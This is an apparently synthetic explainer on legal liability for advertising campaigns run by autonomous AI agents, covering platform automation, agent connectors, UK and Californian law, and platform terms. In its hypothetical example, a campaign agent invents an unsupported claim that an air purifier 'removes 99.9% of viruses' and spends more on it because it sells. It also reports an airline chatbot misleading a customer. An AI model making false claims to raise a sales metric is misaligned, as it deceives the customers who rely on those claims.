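# Responsibility for business campaigns run by autonomous AI agents

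## How a campaign runs without human review

A digital advertising campaign is a set of advertisements that a business pays to place on search engines, social networks, video sites and other online services. Employees of the business or its agency used to make most of the decisions, such as choosing the audience, writing the text, setting the price to pay for a click and moving money from weak advertisements to strong ones. Software has taken over much of that work, and in 2026 several large sellers of online advertising let outside AI systems change their customers' accounts.

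A campaign agent is an AI system that takes marketing actions itself (bidding, targeting, writing, publishing, spending) to pursue a goal someone gave it. It can publish an advertisement that no person has read. If that advertisement misleads customers, breaks a rule or damages the brand, somebody has to answer for it, but lawyers, marketers and platforms disagree about who. The sums are large, with Google, Meta and Amazon together taking roughly $161 billion in advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to exchange4media's *If AI runs the campaign, who owns the mistake?* (2026).

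### The campaign cycle

A campaign runs as a loop that starts with an optimisation target, the measured quantity that the software has to raise or lower, such as sales per pound spent or the cost of winning one new customer. People still choose the target in most cases, but the software's need for examples to learn from limits their choice. *What I Learned Spending Thousands on Meta Ads* (Sobrado, 2026) describes this problem for a small seller. Meta's system needs about 50 of the counted events a week to leave what Meta calls the learning phase, and a new product rarely sells 50 units a week. Sobrado, who sells posters made from running routes, therefore split the path to a purchase into smaller steps (visiting the site, opening an account, making an image), gave each a money value, and planned to shift those values towards real purchases as data came in. Until that shift is complete, the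 software is partly optimising for sign-ups, based on a guess at what they are worth.

Each time a person opens a feed or types a search, the platform, meaning the company that sells the advertising space, then holds an auction for the free slots. It considers both the bid and its own estimate of how likely the person is to respond, so the highest bidder does not always win. On Meta, according to the trade news site PPC Land, a first stage narrows tens of millions of candidate advertisements to thousands in the time a page takes to load, and a second model ranks those that remain. Media buyers used to set bids by hand and revise them occasionally. Automated bidding software calculates a new bid for each auction, which nobody could do by hand. Suppose a product costs £100, the software estimates a 3% chance that this person buys after clicking, and the advertiser wants £4 of sales for every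 £1 spent. Expected sales from the click are £3, so the software can bid up to 75p for it. For someone with a 1% chance, it can bid up to 25p.

Choosing the audience used to be most of a media buyer's job. Buyers selected ages, interests, lists of past customers and, on search engines, the exact words that would trigger an advertisement. According to Search Engine Journal, advertisers using Google's most automated product no longer control those keywords directly and instead supply good material, data and clear goals. Meta's equivalent treats most of what an advertiser enters as a suggestion. PPC Land reports that location and minimum age are the hard limits that remain in practice. Advertisers also complain that a system optimising for clicks tends to drift towards older users who click a lot, whatever audience the brief specified.

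Then the software assembles the advertisement. A copywriter used to write it, a designer laid it out and somebody approved the result. Now the advertiser uploads parts, such as headlines, photographs and video clips, and the software combines them differently for each viewer. The software also makes parts of its own. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* describes a setting that generates headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's web page, domain and current advertisements. Another setting lets Google replace the page the advertisement leads to with one it judges more relevant. Google warns that an automatically generated video may show a customer one product and lead to a page selling another. An advertiser that supplies only a product feed need not write anything. A factual claim about a product can therefore appear at this step with no human author.

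The platform then counts purchases and credits them to the advertisements it showed. Analysts at the advertiser or agency once did this with their own figures. The platform's count can be too high. PPC Land cites one test in which Meta's automated campaigns caused only 17% of the purchases that Meta's reports credited to them, though other products may do better. In a separate dispute, former Meta product manager Samujjal Purkayastha alleged in August 2025 that the company had overstated returns on one type of advertisement by 17% to 19% because it counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue. Meta has not publicly resolved the allegation.

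The size of these errors matters because the software uses the measurements in the last step, reallocating the budget. It moves money to the advertisements, audiences and placements that score well, and the loop begins again. A person used to make these transfers after reading a report, but software makes them continuously, so a fault can spread before anyone has read about it. For example, PPC Land reports that on 23 April 2024 thousands of Meta accounts spent their daily budgets within hours.

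### Human review and monitoring

People who say that a campaign has "human oversight" may mean either human review or monitoring. In human review, a person checks an action before it takes effect, as when a manager reads and approves a draft advertisement. Monitoring happens after actions have taken effect, and either people or software can do it. For example, a manager might open a dashboard on Tuesday to see what ran on Monday, when customers have already read any false advertisement that ran.

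Marketers have mostly stopped asking to review each decision. Amit Mathur of Finolex Cables, an Indian manufacturer, told exchange4media that approving every one "would undermine the value of automation". Megha Agarwal, marketing chief at the office-space company Table Space, would rather set firm boundaries on whom the brand targets and where it appears, and let the software run freely within them. Software outside the agent can enforce some boundaries of this kind, such as spending caps, whatever the agent does, but an instruction in the agent's brief works only if the agent follows it.

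How much review survives in practice depends on how the advertiser has arranged things, and by late 2026 there were three main arrangements.

### Automation inside the platform

The oldest and by far the largest arrangement uses the platform's own software. In Google's Performance Max, launched in 2021, the advertiser sets a goal and a budget and supplies material. Google's system then bids, finds audiences and builds advertisements across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and its other services. Advertisers can still set some limits, including lists of search terms and brands to avoid. AI Max, a newer Google product, can rewrite the text of search advertisements and choose the page they link to.

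Meta's version is Advantage+. The advertiser provides an objective, a budget, a country and a set of images or videos, and the system determines who sees which version of the ad, where, and at what price. Meta counts a campaign as fully automated only if the advertiser leaves budget, audience and placement all open. Excluding even one placement removes the campaign from the automated tier, which strongly discourages exclusions. Exclusions have also become weaker. Since October 2025, a default setting has let up to 5% of a budget go to each placement the advertiser excluded. In August 2026, some advertisers reported that the placement control had disappeared from their accounts, leaving them a rule that can cut a bid by at most 90%. That rule can make an ad unlikely to appear in a placement but cannot block it.

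Adoption is high and still rising. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July, finance chief Susan Li said that Advantage+ was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year, and that over 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making advertisements. PPC Land puts that annual rate at $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and roughly $20 billion at the end of 2024. At $75 billion a year, Advantage+ accounts for nearly a third of Meta's advertising revenue, which was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Advertising revenue rose to $63.1 billion in the third quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta ad revenue growth more than doubles Google Search*. The share of advertisers using Google's Performance Max rose from 60% in 2024 to 71% in 2025, according to a survey quoted by exchange4media and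 conducted by Fluency, which sells advertising automation.

These figures measure the use of automation and do not show how many campaigns run without human review. Many of those 9 million businesses presumably read the tool's text before publishing it.

Advertising platforms are now adding AI agents. Financial Express reported in October 2026 that Meta was testing an assistant in its advertising software that plans campaigns and manages targeting and budgets on request. It also reported that Walmart already had a similar assistant, called Marty, and that Amazon was rebuilding its advertising platform around agents.

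### An outside agent with access to the account

In the second arrangement, the agent belongs to the advertiser or its agency, or comes from a vendor (a company that supplies the agent or its underlying model but does not sell the advertising space). The agent works on the platform from outside, through a programming interface. Most new connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI system find out what another program allows it to do and then do it. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) counts seven platforms with official MCP connections in November 2026: Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X. The article's summary describes letting an agent read data as a convenience and letting it make changes as a delegation. The platforms differ widely in how much they delegate.

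Of the three companies whose permissions are described here, Meta delegates the most to agents. It first opened its accounts to agents such as Anthropic's Claude on 29 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), and in July it extended the connection to any developer with a Meta app. Meta's announcement, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026), lists permission to create, edit and delete campaigns, advertisements and custom audiences, manage product catalogues, and run experiments. The account's owner can set rules that make the agent read-only or require approval for its changes. Levitan and Patel suggest starting with such restrictions and loosening them "as confidence grows", so they seem to expect many customers to stop reviewing changes eventually.

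X's ads connection gives AI agents 23 tools, ten of which can change a live account, but by default every campaign an agent creates stays paused until a person activates it (Rijo, *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*, 2026).

Google has moved more slowly. Its official connection could only read data until 2 November 2026, when a new version let agents create text, image and video assets, upload videos and manage labels. Agents still cannot use it to create or change campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords. *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new abilities were on by default, while Google's own guide still described the connection as read-only. A firm that approved the tool based on the guide could have unknowingly installed an agent able to add material to its account.

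Connectors from other companies can do more on Google Ads than Google's own connector can. *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads*, written for Search Engine Journal by the founder of Optmyzr, which sells such a connector, describes a marketer who asks Claude at 7:40 in the morning which accounts overspent the day before, then tells it to pause two groups of ads and draft a note to the client. The marketer never opens Google's software. The first request is only monitoring, and the second comes from a person who has at least considered the action. Many firms will stop there, but others let the agent monitor, decide and act on its own. Triple Whale has connected Meta's tools to an agent called Moby, which it describes as an "autonomous AI operator for ecommerce brands".

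Adoption is harder to measure here than for the platforms' own automation. Most of the official connections that can make changes to accounts are less than a year old.

### Agents that also deal with customers

In the third arrangement, the agent's work extends beyond advertising. It may write marketing emails, recruit and brief influencers (people with a following whom a brand pays to promote it), change prices or grant refunds. Each task is handled by connecting another tool to the same agent, so moving from the second arrangement to the third can be a small technical step.

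Selling by chat is the best-documented part of running a campaign without human review. Meta's Business Agents answer questions, recommend products and handle support on WhatsApp and Messenger. Mark Zuckerberg said on the July 2026 call that more than a million businesses were using them every week to talk to customers or complete sales. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company with nearly 400 locations, has an agent that handles the entire booking, including vehicle choice, pricing and payment, in as few as three messages for a returning customer. Zuckerberg wants to extend the product into a "business-in-a-box" that can help start and run a company. There is much less evidence that firms have combined all these functions in one unsupervised agent. When a firm does, the agent's statements reach customers in individual conversations, so a false one leaves no public advertisement for a competitor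 or regulator to notice.

### Who instructs, pays and can stop whom

Six parties recur in every dispute about these systems. The advertiser is the business whose goods or services the campaign promotes.

| Party | Instructs | Pays | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | The agency, and the agent directly or through it | Agency, platform and vendor | The campaign, and the agent's access to the account |
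| Agency | The agent and the platform's tools, for its client | The platform or vendor, usually with the client's money | Campaigns in the accounts it manages |
| Platform | Its own automation, within the advertiser's settings | Its own suppliers | Any advertisement, any account, any outside agent's connection |
| Vendor | The agent, through its design and default settings | The maker of the model, if that is another company | The service as a whole |
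| Customer | Nobody | The advertiser, for the product | Nobody directly; a customer can complain, sue or shop elsewhere |
| Regulator | Any of the companies, within its legal powers | Nobody | Unlawful advertising, by order or through a court |

The advertiser provides the money and instructions but often doesn't know what the software did, while the platform or vendor that built it does. Under the first arrangement, the platform both supplies the automation and earns revenue from the spending that the automation directs. The agency's position has changed most, because the software now makes the choices the agency used to make, though the agency still presents the results to the client. The platforms' terms leave responsibility with the advertiser.

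### The air purifier

In a hypothetical campaign, an online retailer of air purifiers licenses a campaign agent from a vendor and connects the agent to its account on a large platform. The retailer gives the agent a budget and the product page, and tells it to maximise sales of one purifier model. The platform offers a rule that would hold each new advertisement for approval, but the retailer leaves it off.

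The agent writes dozens of versions of the advertisement, and the platform shows each to some of its users. One version claims that the purifier "removes 99.9% of viruses". Nobody at the retailer wrote or saw this claim, and the retailer has no test result to support it. This version sells more purifiers than the others, so the agent spends more of the budget on it and writes similar versions. By the time an employee opens a report, thousands of people have read the claim and some have bought a purifier because of it.

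No component malfunctioned. The agent raised the metric it was assigned to raise, and the auction, measurement and reallocation all worked. With the approval rule on, the sentence would at least have been shown to a person before publication. Monitoring could have taken the advertisement down the next morning, too late for the people who bought on the first day.

The arrangement also affects who writes the sentence and who sees it. Here the vendor's agent wrote it and the platform only carried it. If the retailer had used the platform's text generator, the platform would have both written and published it. If a sales agent had used the same sentence to answer a customer's question on WhatsApp, perhaps only that customer would have seen it.

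There are three main views on who should answer for the advertisement. The first is that the retailer should, because the advertisement sold its product, in its name, through an agent it chose to use. The second is that responsibility follows control, so the platform or the vendor should answer to the extent that its system produced the claim and the retailer had no real means of preventing it. The third is that existing law leaves gaps, because some rules require a person who made the claim or knew of it, and without such a person, the customers who believed the claim may bear the loss.

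## The case for holding the advertiser responsible

The case against the air-purifier retailer starts with its own decisions. It chose the agent, set the target and left the approval rule off, and it kept the profit when the claim about viruses sold more purifiers. On this view, a business that does this cannot blame somebody else just because software wrote the claim.

The customer's position matters as much. Someone who bought a purifier because of the claim has a receipt with the retailer's name on it, but has probably never heard of the vendor and cannot tell whose model wrote the advertisement. Suing the agent itself would be pointless. *Request for Signature* (2025), a Children's Advocacy Institute letter urging California's governor to sign a bill on AI and liability, notes that AI has no bank account or liability insurance. The letter compares a company that blames its AI with a negligent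 dog owner who blames the dog.

Liability also affects how carefully companies behave. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the same bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), argues that the prospect of paying for harm leads companies to test and monitor their systems, while immunity leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The advertiser can take many of the easy precautions. It can require approval for health claims, cap spending, or give the agent a list of claims that the company can prove. Accepting ignorance as an excuse would discourage advertisers from checking on their agents, because a retailer that never read its reports would be safer from liability than one that read them every day.

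### The UK regulator's guidance

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has applied this reasoning to marketing. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, it tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". If a shop assistant told a customer that a purifier removed 99.9% of viruses, the customer would complain to the shop, and the shop could not excuse itself by saying the assistant had made it up. The CMA adds that the rule holds even when another company designed or supplies the agent, so the retailer cannot redirect complaints to the vendor.

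Most of the guidance describes what a responsible business would do. The business should tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. Before launch, it should train and test the agent to respect customers' rights and not mislead them by what it says or leaves out. If the agent comes from a vendor, the business should check that the vendor has done this. After launch, it should monitor the results and correct problems quickly, particularly when the agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers.

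One of the CMA's four worked examples is a marketing campaign. Prices must include every unavoidable charge, product information must be accurate, discounts must be genuine and paid endorsements must be labelled. Someone with appropriate experience should review the campaign regularly, especially its public statements. If the agent does not consistently make influencers label their paid posts, the CMA says the business should quickly change the agent's prompts and the workflow around it.

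This example supports monitoring more clearly than human review. "Regularly" could mean every hour or every month, and the example doesn't require a person to approve an advertisement before it appears. Elsewhere in the guidance, the CMA does ask for a "human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent is making correct decisions. That is difficult to reconcile with an agent that writes dozens of advertisements for one product, and a person may not be able to keep up with the checking.

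The air-purifier retailer would have a weak answer for the CMA, because it gave the agent no instructions about health claims and assigned nobody to check what the agent published. Taking the advertisement down the next morning would follow the advice to fix problems quickly and might persuade the CMA not to bring a case.

The CMA explains its thinking in a companion research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). It is concerned with the effect on consumers' decisions, whatever technology produced it. It cites its own action against websites that made false claims of urgency, where the fault lay partly in the design of the page. It also warns that the risk of manipulative design may grow where agents optimise for conversion, the share of visitors who buy. The purifier agent had a target of that kind.

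The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers. The fining power comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, according to the law firm Ashurst's *Free agent?*.

The guidance records how the CMA interprets the 2024 Act and other consumer legislation, but it is not law, and a court could interpret them differently. By June 2026 the CMA's work on AI agents had been mainly research and guidance, according to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*. The comparison with employees therefore remained largely untested. It is also limited, because employers are not legally responsible for everything an employee does.

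### The Air Canada chatbot

At least one company, Air Canada, has tried in a formal hearing to deny responsibility for its software. It did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The decision does not bind courts in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, but California's legislators cited it repeatedly a year later.

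Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. It also linked to a page with the real rule, that passengers had to apply before the flight. Air Canada refused a refund, although it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reported that Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian dollars, the difference between the regular and bereavement fares.

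Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this caused him a loss.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The BBC later attributed the phrase about a separate legal entity to the airline, but in the passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reproduces, it is Rivers's description of what the airline's argument implied. Air Canada seems to have made a broader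 and even less promising claim, since companies routinely answer for what their human representatives tell customers.

Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but it could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one against the other. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. He awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*), and fees brought the total to $812.02.

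A purifier buyer could use much of this reasoning. The advertisement appeared in the retailer's name, just as the chatbot appeared on the airline's website. The retailer could not avoid liability by showing that its product page described the purifier accurately. But the buyer would still have to prove that they relied on the advertisement, and a buyer who chose the purifier for its price would lose.

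The decision supports holding the advertiser responsible less than its fame suggests, because it rests on negligence and a company that took reasonable care might win. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a law firm's commentary on the case, notes that Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The airline might have tried to defend itself by describing how it had trained and tested the system. It also did not appear to rely on any disclaimer in its website's terms. A better-prepared defendant could use both defences, though evidence about testing would hurt the purifier retailer, which did no testing.

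### Contracts made by software

Long before chatbots, American courts considered whether a business could get out of a contract because its computer had made it without human approval. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had made.

Two statutes later turned this into a general rule. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued the first, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), in 1999 as a model law for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Both define an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts on its own, at least in part, without a person reviewing what it does. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers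 the federal definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents.

Section 14 of UETA, codified in West Virginia as *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if nobody knew of or reviewed what they did. It also allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a human customer. In response to the objection that no person at the business intended the deal, the drafters wrote in their comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic agent's actions to the person whose tool it is, never to the machine.

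These rules bind the retailer to the platform as well as to its customers. When the agent buys clicks, the retailer owes the platform for them even though no employee saw the purchase. If a sales agent on WhatsApp accepts an order for a purifier at a discount, the retailer is probably bound to sell it at that price.

UETA has a separate rule for mistakes, which favours the individual customer. Suppose a customer means to order one purifier and types 11. If the retailer's software gave no chance to catch the error, the customer can cancel by reporting it promptly and sending the purifiers back unused. The drafters wanted to encourage businesses to add confirmation screens. A retailer has no such right when its agent quotes the wrong price, and must rely on its contract or the ordinary law of mistake.

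None of this settles who is responsible for the claim about viruses. UETA does not change the substance of contract law, so ordinary rules decide whether the claim became a promise to the buyer. The E-SIGN Act, according to the official text in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, does not change other legal duties, such as the disclosures a business owes to consumers. It also protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and courts have to look outside the Act to decide when it is. The statutes do establish that a business cannot escape a contract merely because nobody reviewed it.

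The drafters' reason for this is less convincing today. They wrote that the user of a tool answers for its results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". Almost the same sentence appears in a Canadian textbook, and McCarthy Tétrault's commentary traces it from there into judgments in British Columbia and Hong Kong. Yet the drafters expected that software might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to deal with that when it happened. Proskauer adds that a vendor may program its agent to favour the vendor's interests over those of the business that uses it, for example by buying from a preferred partner. It is then less obvious that the business intended what the agent did.

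### California's barred defence

California has made it much less useful for defendants to argue about whether a machine acted of its own will. Assembly Bill 316 passed its final votes 78 to 0 and 38 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The section has three clauses, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

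Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with varying levels of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A campaign agent that writes advertisements easily meets this definition, as does software that learns what to bid. A fixed rule that pauses an advertisement after £100 of spending probably does not, because it infers nothing.

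Under clause (b) of AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The air-purifier retailer used the agent, so it could not avoid liability in a Californian court by arguing that the agent invented the virus claim by itself. The vendor developed the agent, so the same clause would stop the vendor from blaming it. AB 316 does not specify which of the two companies should pay.

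Clause (c) keeps the other defences. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, for instance that the buyer never saw the advertisement, and can argue that the harm was not foreseeable. It can also present evidence of comparative fault, meaning that another person or company deserves some or all of the blame. The retailer could use this defence to argue that the vendor sold an agent known to invent test results.

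The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff knew of no defendant who had won with the barred argument, and the Assembly committee's staff described the bill as writing down the "obvious". Industry groups still objected, and TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that the bill risked creating strict liability, which needs no proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. The Assembly committee's staff rejected this reading, and the person suing must still prove every element of the claim. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that amendments on 2 September 2025 then spelled out the surviving defences.

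Those amendments left courts with a difficult distinction to make. In May 2025, before the change, the Assembly committee quoted a prediction that the bill would rule out the argument that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A defendant therefore cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no careful business would have expected what the agent did. In many cases these arguments will be nearly the same. The purifier retailer would probably lose with either argument, because false claims are an obvious risk when a business tells a text-writing system to maximise sales and nobody checks the text.

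### An advertiser that could not have known

The original purifier case is easy for this view because the retailer had a simple way to stop the claim and didn't use it. Suppose instead that the retailer had turned on the approval rule and told the agent to use only claims from the product page. One night, a platform update switched the rule off without notice, and the virus claim ran for six hours until an employee arrived and removed it. Such changes do happen, as when Google's connector gained new abilities that were on by default.

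The authorities fairly consistently hold careless advertisers responsible, but they disagree about careful ones. The CMA states twice in its guidance that a business is ultimately responsible if its agent does something illegal, so the retailer would still be responsible in the UK on the regulator's reading. It might win under the reasoning in *Moffatt* because it had taken reasonable care. In California, it could argue that it could not have foreseen the update and that the platform was at fault.

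Critics say that liability in such a case is unfair and achieves nothing, since the retailer had already taken every available precaution. The Assembly committee's staff expected some hard cases, in which an AI tool would do something that its owner did not want and that could not be traced to a human design choice.

People who hold the advertiser responsible reply that the retailer's control began earlier, when it chose this agent and this platform, and that it could have run a smaller campaign by hand instead. This argument is stronger against large advertisers than small ones, because a shop with a few thousand pounds to spend can't negotiate with Meta over its settings.

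The case for holding the retailer responsible is stronger when it compares the retailer with its customer. The customer had even less control over the advertisement, and the retailer has the customer's money. Agency law has a similar idea, called apparent authority. According to Baker McKenzie, it arises when a business's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that its agent has permission to act. A customer who reads an advertisement in the retailer's name cannot see the instructions behind it. This is a good reason to make the retailer refund people who bought because of the claim, since a refund mostly reverses a sale the retailer should not have made. It is a much weaker reason to fine a retailer that did everything it could.

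The retailer could also pass the loss on by refunding its customers and then claiming against the vendor or the platform, which would spare each buyer from having to prove whose software failed. How much it recovered would depend largely on its contracts. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover claims arising from their use. Under such terms, a careful retailer could pay for another company's mistake and recover nothing, unless a court refused to enforce the terms or the people harmed could sue the platform directly, as the plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* are attempting to do.

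## The case for holding platforms and vendors responsible

The retailer whose approval rule disappeared overnight had acted sensibly, but the false claim still ran because another company changed its software. People who want to hold someone other than the advertiser responsible in such a case usually start with who had control. "Accountability should follow control," Jacob Joseph of CleverTap, which sells marketing software, told exchange4media. Joseph was talking about agencies, which he thinks should answer for the objectives, inputs and limits they set, but not for an opaque decision they could neither see nor influence. An advertiser in the same position can make the same argument.

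Prasun Kumar, marketing chief of the property site Magicbricks, would keep the brand accountable, but he doesn't think clicking "Enable AI" should amount to signing a blank cheque. He wants platforms to provide more safeguards as they make more decisions themselves: limits set before launch, a view of the platform's decisions, a record of every asset and placement, and a way to undo changes. Magicbricks buys advertising, so Kumar has an interest in who bears the losses. His list is still useful because a court could check each item, whereas "control" alone could mean almost anything.

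The platforms answer that advertisers choose these tools and can switch them off. Meta's developer guide *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* partly supports this. Advertisers using the API must opt in to AI-written text for each advertisement, and the advertisement stays paused by default until somebody activates it. According to Social Media Today, advertisers can also list words that Meta's AI must not use. A platform also knows less about a product than its seller does. Google cannot tell whether a purifier removes 99.9% of viruses, but the retailer can ask the manufacturer for the test results.

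That is a good answer when the switch works and using it has few drawbacks. It is weaker when excluding one placement removes a campaign from Meta's automated tier, or when a control disappears from the account. A preview also helps only if the advertiser spots the problem. In an example from Meta's guide, the text "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price" appears beside four livelier versions, one promising an "unbeatable price". A busy shopkeeper could easily approve that version without noticing that it compares the shop's prices with every competitor's.

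### What advertisers agree to

Google's advertising terms used to reflect the idea that automation was the customer's choice. A version dated November 2021 allowed Google to format advertisements with automated tools, and separately offered "optional" features that could help select or generate targets, advertisements and destinations (the pages that advertisements lead to). Customers did not have to authorise those features, but were solely responsible for the results if they used them.

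Google Ads' new terms took effect on 1 July 2026. Common Thread Collective's *Google Ads New Terms of Service* (2026), a marketing agency's guide, quotes the main change, which is that customers now authorise Google to use automated features to "format, select, or generate targets, ads, or destinations on Customer's behalf". The new terms also drop the word "optional", according to a comparison by Google's Gemini chatbot reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Terms of Service Updated For AI Changes After 8 Years* (2026). The agency's guide also reports this removal.

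The practical change is limited. Common Thread Collective notes that advertisers can still turn off individual features, such as the one that replaces the landing page. Customers also remain responsible for generated advertisements, as they were under the old terms. However, they used to authorise generation by choosing a feature, and now do so by having an account. This gives Google a firmer contractual permission but weakens the argument that each advertiser chose the automation. Anthony Higman, who founded the advertising company AdSQUIRE, sees the change as a further loss of advertisers' control.

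Google's notice to advertisers also refers to their "continued obligation to review, approve, or remove" everything its features generate. PPC Land's *Google Ads tells advertisers how their inputs will be used* (2026) reads "continued" to mean an ongoing duty, which one approval at launch would not satisfy. Advertisers generated nearly 70 million assets with Google's AI in the last quarter of 2025, or about 760,000 a day. Google's summary allows either human review or monitoring. An advertiser that does neither has broken its agreement with Google, which would help Google in a dispute between them.

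The 2021 terms also favoured Google financially. Google gave no warranty, did not promise to tell customers about defects, and limited most damages to what the customer owed it for the previous 30 days. The customer had to cover Google's costs from third-party claims related to the customer's advertisements, and the limit did not apply to those costs. So a retailer that had spent £6,000 in the month before a bad advertisement could recover at most £6,000 from Google, but might owe Google far more if buyers sued. According to Gemini's comparison, the 30-day limit was still in place in 2026 but now counts only spending on the account in dispute.

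American advertisers who want to recover losses from Google generally have to go to arbitration, a private process that replaces court. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Google Seeks to Change the Rules as Advertisers File Arbitration Demands*, a law firm's critical commentary, describes a new rule that applies when the same group helps to bring 25 or more similar claims. The claims are divided into batches of up to 100, with one arbitrator and one award per batch. Google describes this as more efficient. Batching could help a small advertiser by sharing the cost of a claim too small to pursue alone, but it also ties the result to other people's cases.

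Google accepts a more even contract in Australia. Under its terms there, changed in November 2023, the customer's promise to cover outsiders' claims excludes any claim that results directly from Google's own negligence or misconduct. The terms cap each side's liability at the greater of three months' spending or 25,000 Australian dollars, although the customer's promise again falls outside the cap. Google also acknowledges in the terms that Australian consumer law gives customers some rights that no contract can remove.

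Meta's terms allocate responsibility in much the same way. According to exchange4media, its Self-Serve Ad Terms make advertisers "solely responsible" for content, targeting and placements, and separate terms for generative AI cover advertisements that Meta's own tools write. Meta's developer guide tells advertisers to preview AI-made advertisements before publishing them and gives no warranty that the generated text is accurate, wording that Meta kept when it updated the guide in June 2026. Google's notice stresses a continuing duty, so an advertiser that uses both platforms has agreed to do more reviewing than many firms probably do.

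### Why the contract does not settle it

A contract that makes a retailer solely responsible for its advertisements on Google binds only Google and the retailer. It doesn't limit the rights of someone who bought a purifier and never agreed to those terms, or the powers of a regulator, which come from legislation. If the law makes a platform liable to the buyer, the platform must pay the buyer and then use its contract to recover the money from the retailer. If the retailer is bankrupt or was fraudulent from the start, the platform bears the loss.

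The buyer also could not sue the retailer for neglecting a duty to review that it owed to Google, because Google's 2021 terms gave outsiders almost no rights under the agreement.

Ankit Sahni, a lawyer at the Indian firm Ajay Sahni Associates, told exchange4media that platforms cannot necessarily contract out of liability that a statute imposes. He expects liability to depend on who supplied the underlying claim, who configured the tool, who could review or override its output, and who took a real part in making or targeting the advertisement. He considers a platform hardest to defend when its own system generated the claim and the advertiser had little meaningful control. His prediction applies the control principle to the law, but it faces an obstacle in the United States, where a statute has protected platforms for three decades.

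### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If someone posts a fraudulent advertisement on Facebook, a victim generally cannot sue Meta as though Meta had made the false statement. Courts apply this protection even when the platform earned money from the post.

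The protection covers only information provided by somebody else. Under the Act, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information is a provider of it, and an advertisement can have more than one provider. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in a case about the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what is allegedly illegal about the content. Writing the false sentence presumably counts as a material contribution, though supplying a blank text box doesn't.

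Generative AI is hard to classify as either a text box or a copywriter. National Law Review sets out the case for protection: the output depends on what the user asks for, and the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. By that reasoning, a text generator is as neutral as a search box. But in many cases the advertiser asked only for more sales, and the system chose the words.

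*Forrest v. Meta* (2024) gave an early sign of how courts might rule. A prominent businessman sued Meta over advertisements in which scammers impersonated him to sell sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's systems determined how the finished advertisements looked and optimised them for the audience. A federal court in California held that Meta's role in creating the advertisements was a factual dispute it could not resolve on a motion to dismiss.

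### Bouck and Suddeth

On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, of the same federal district, decided two more cases about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. He rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in *Bouck* but accepted it in *Suddeth*.

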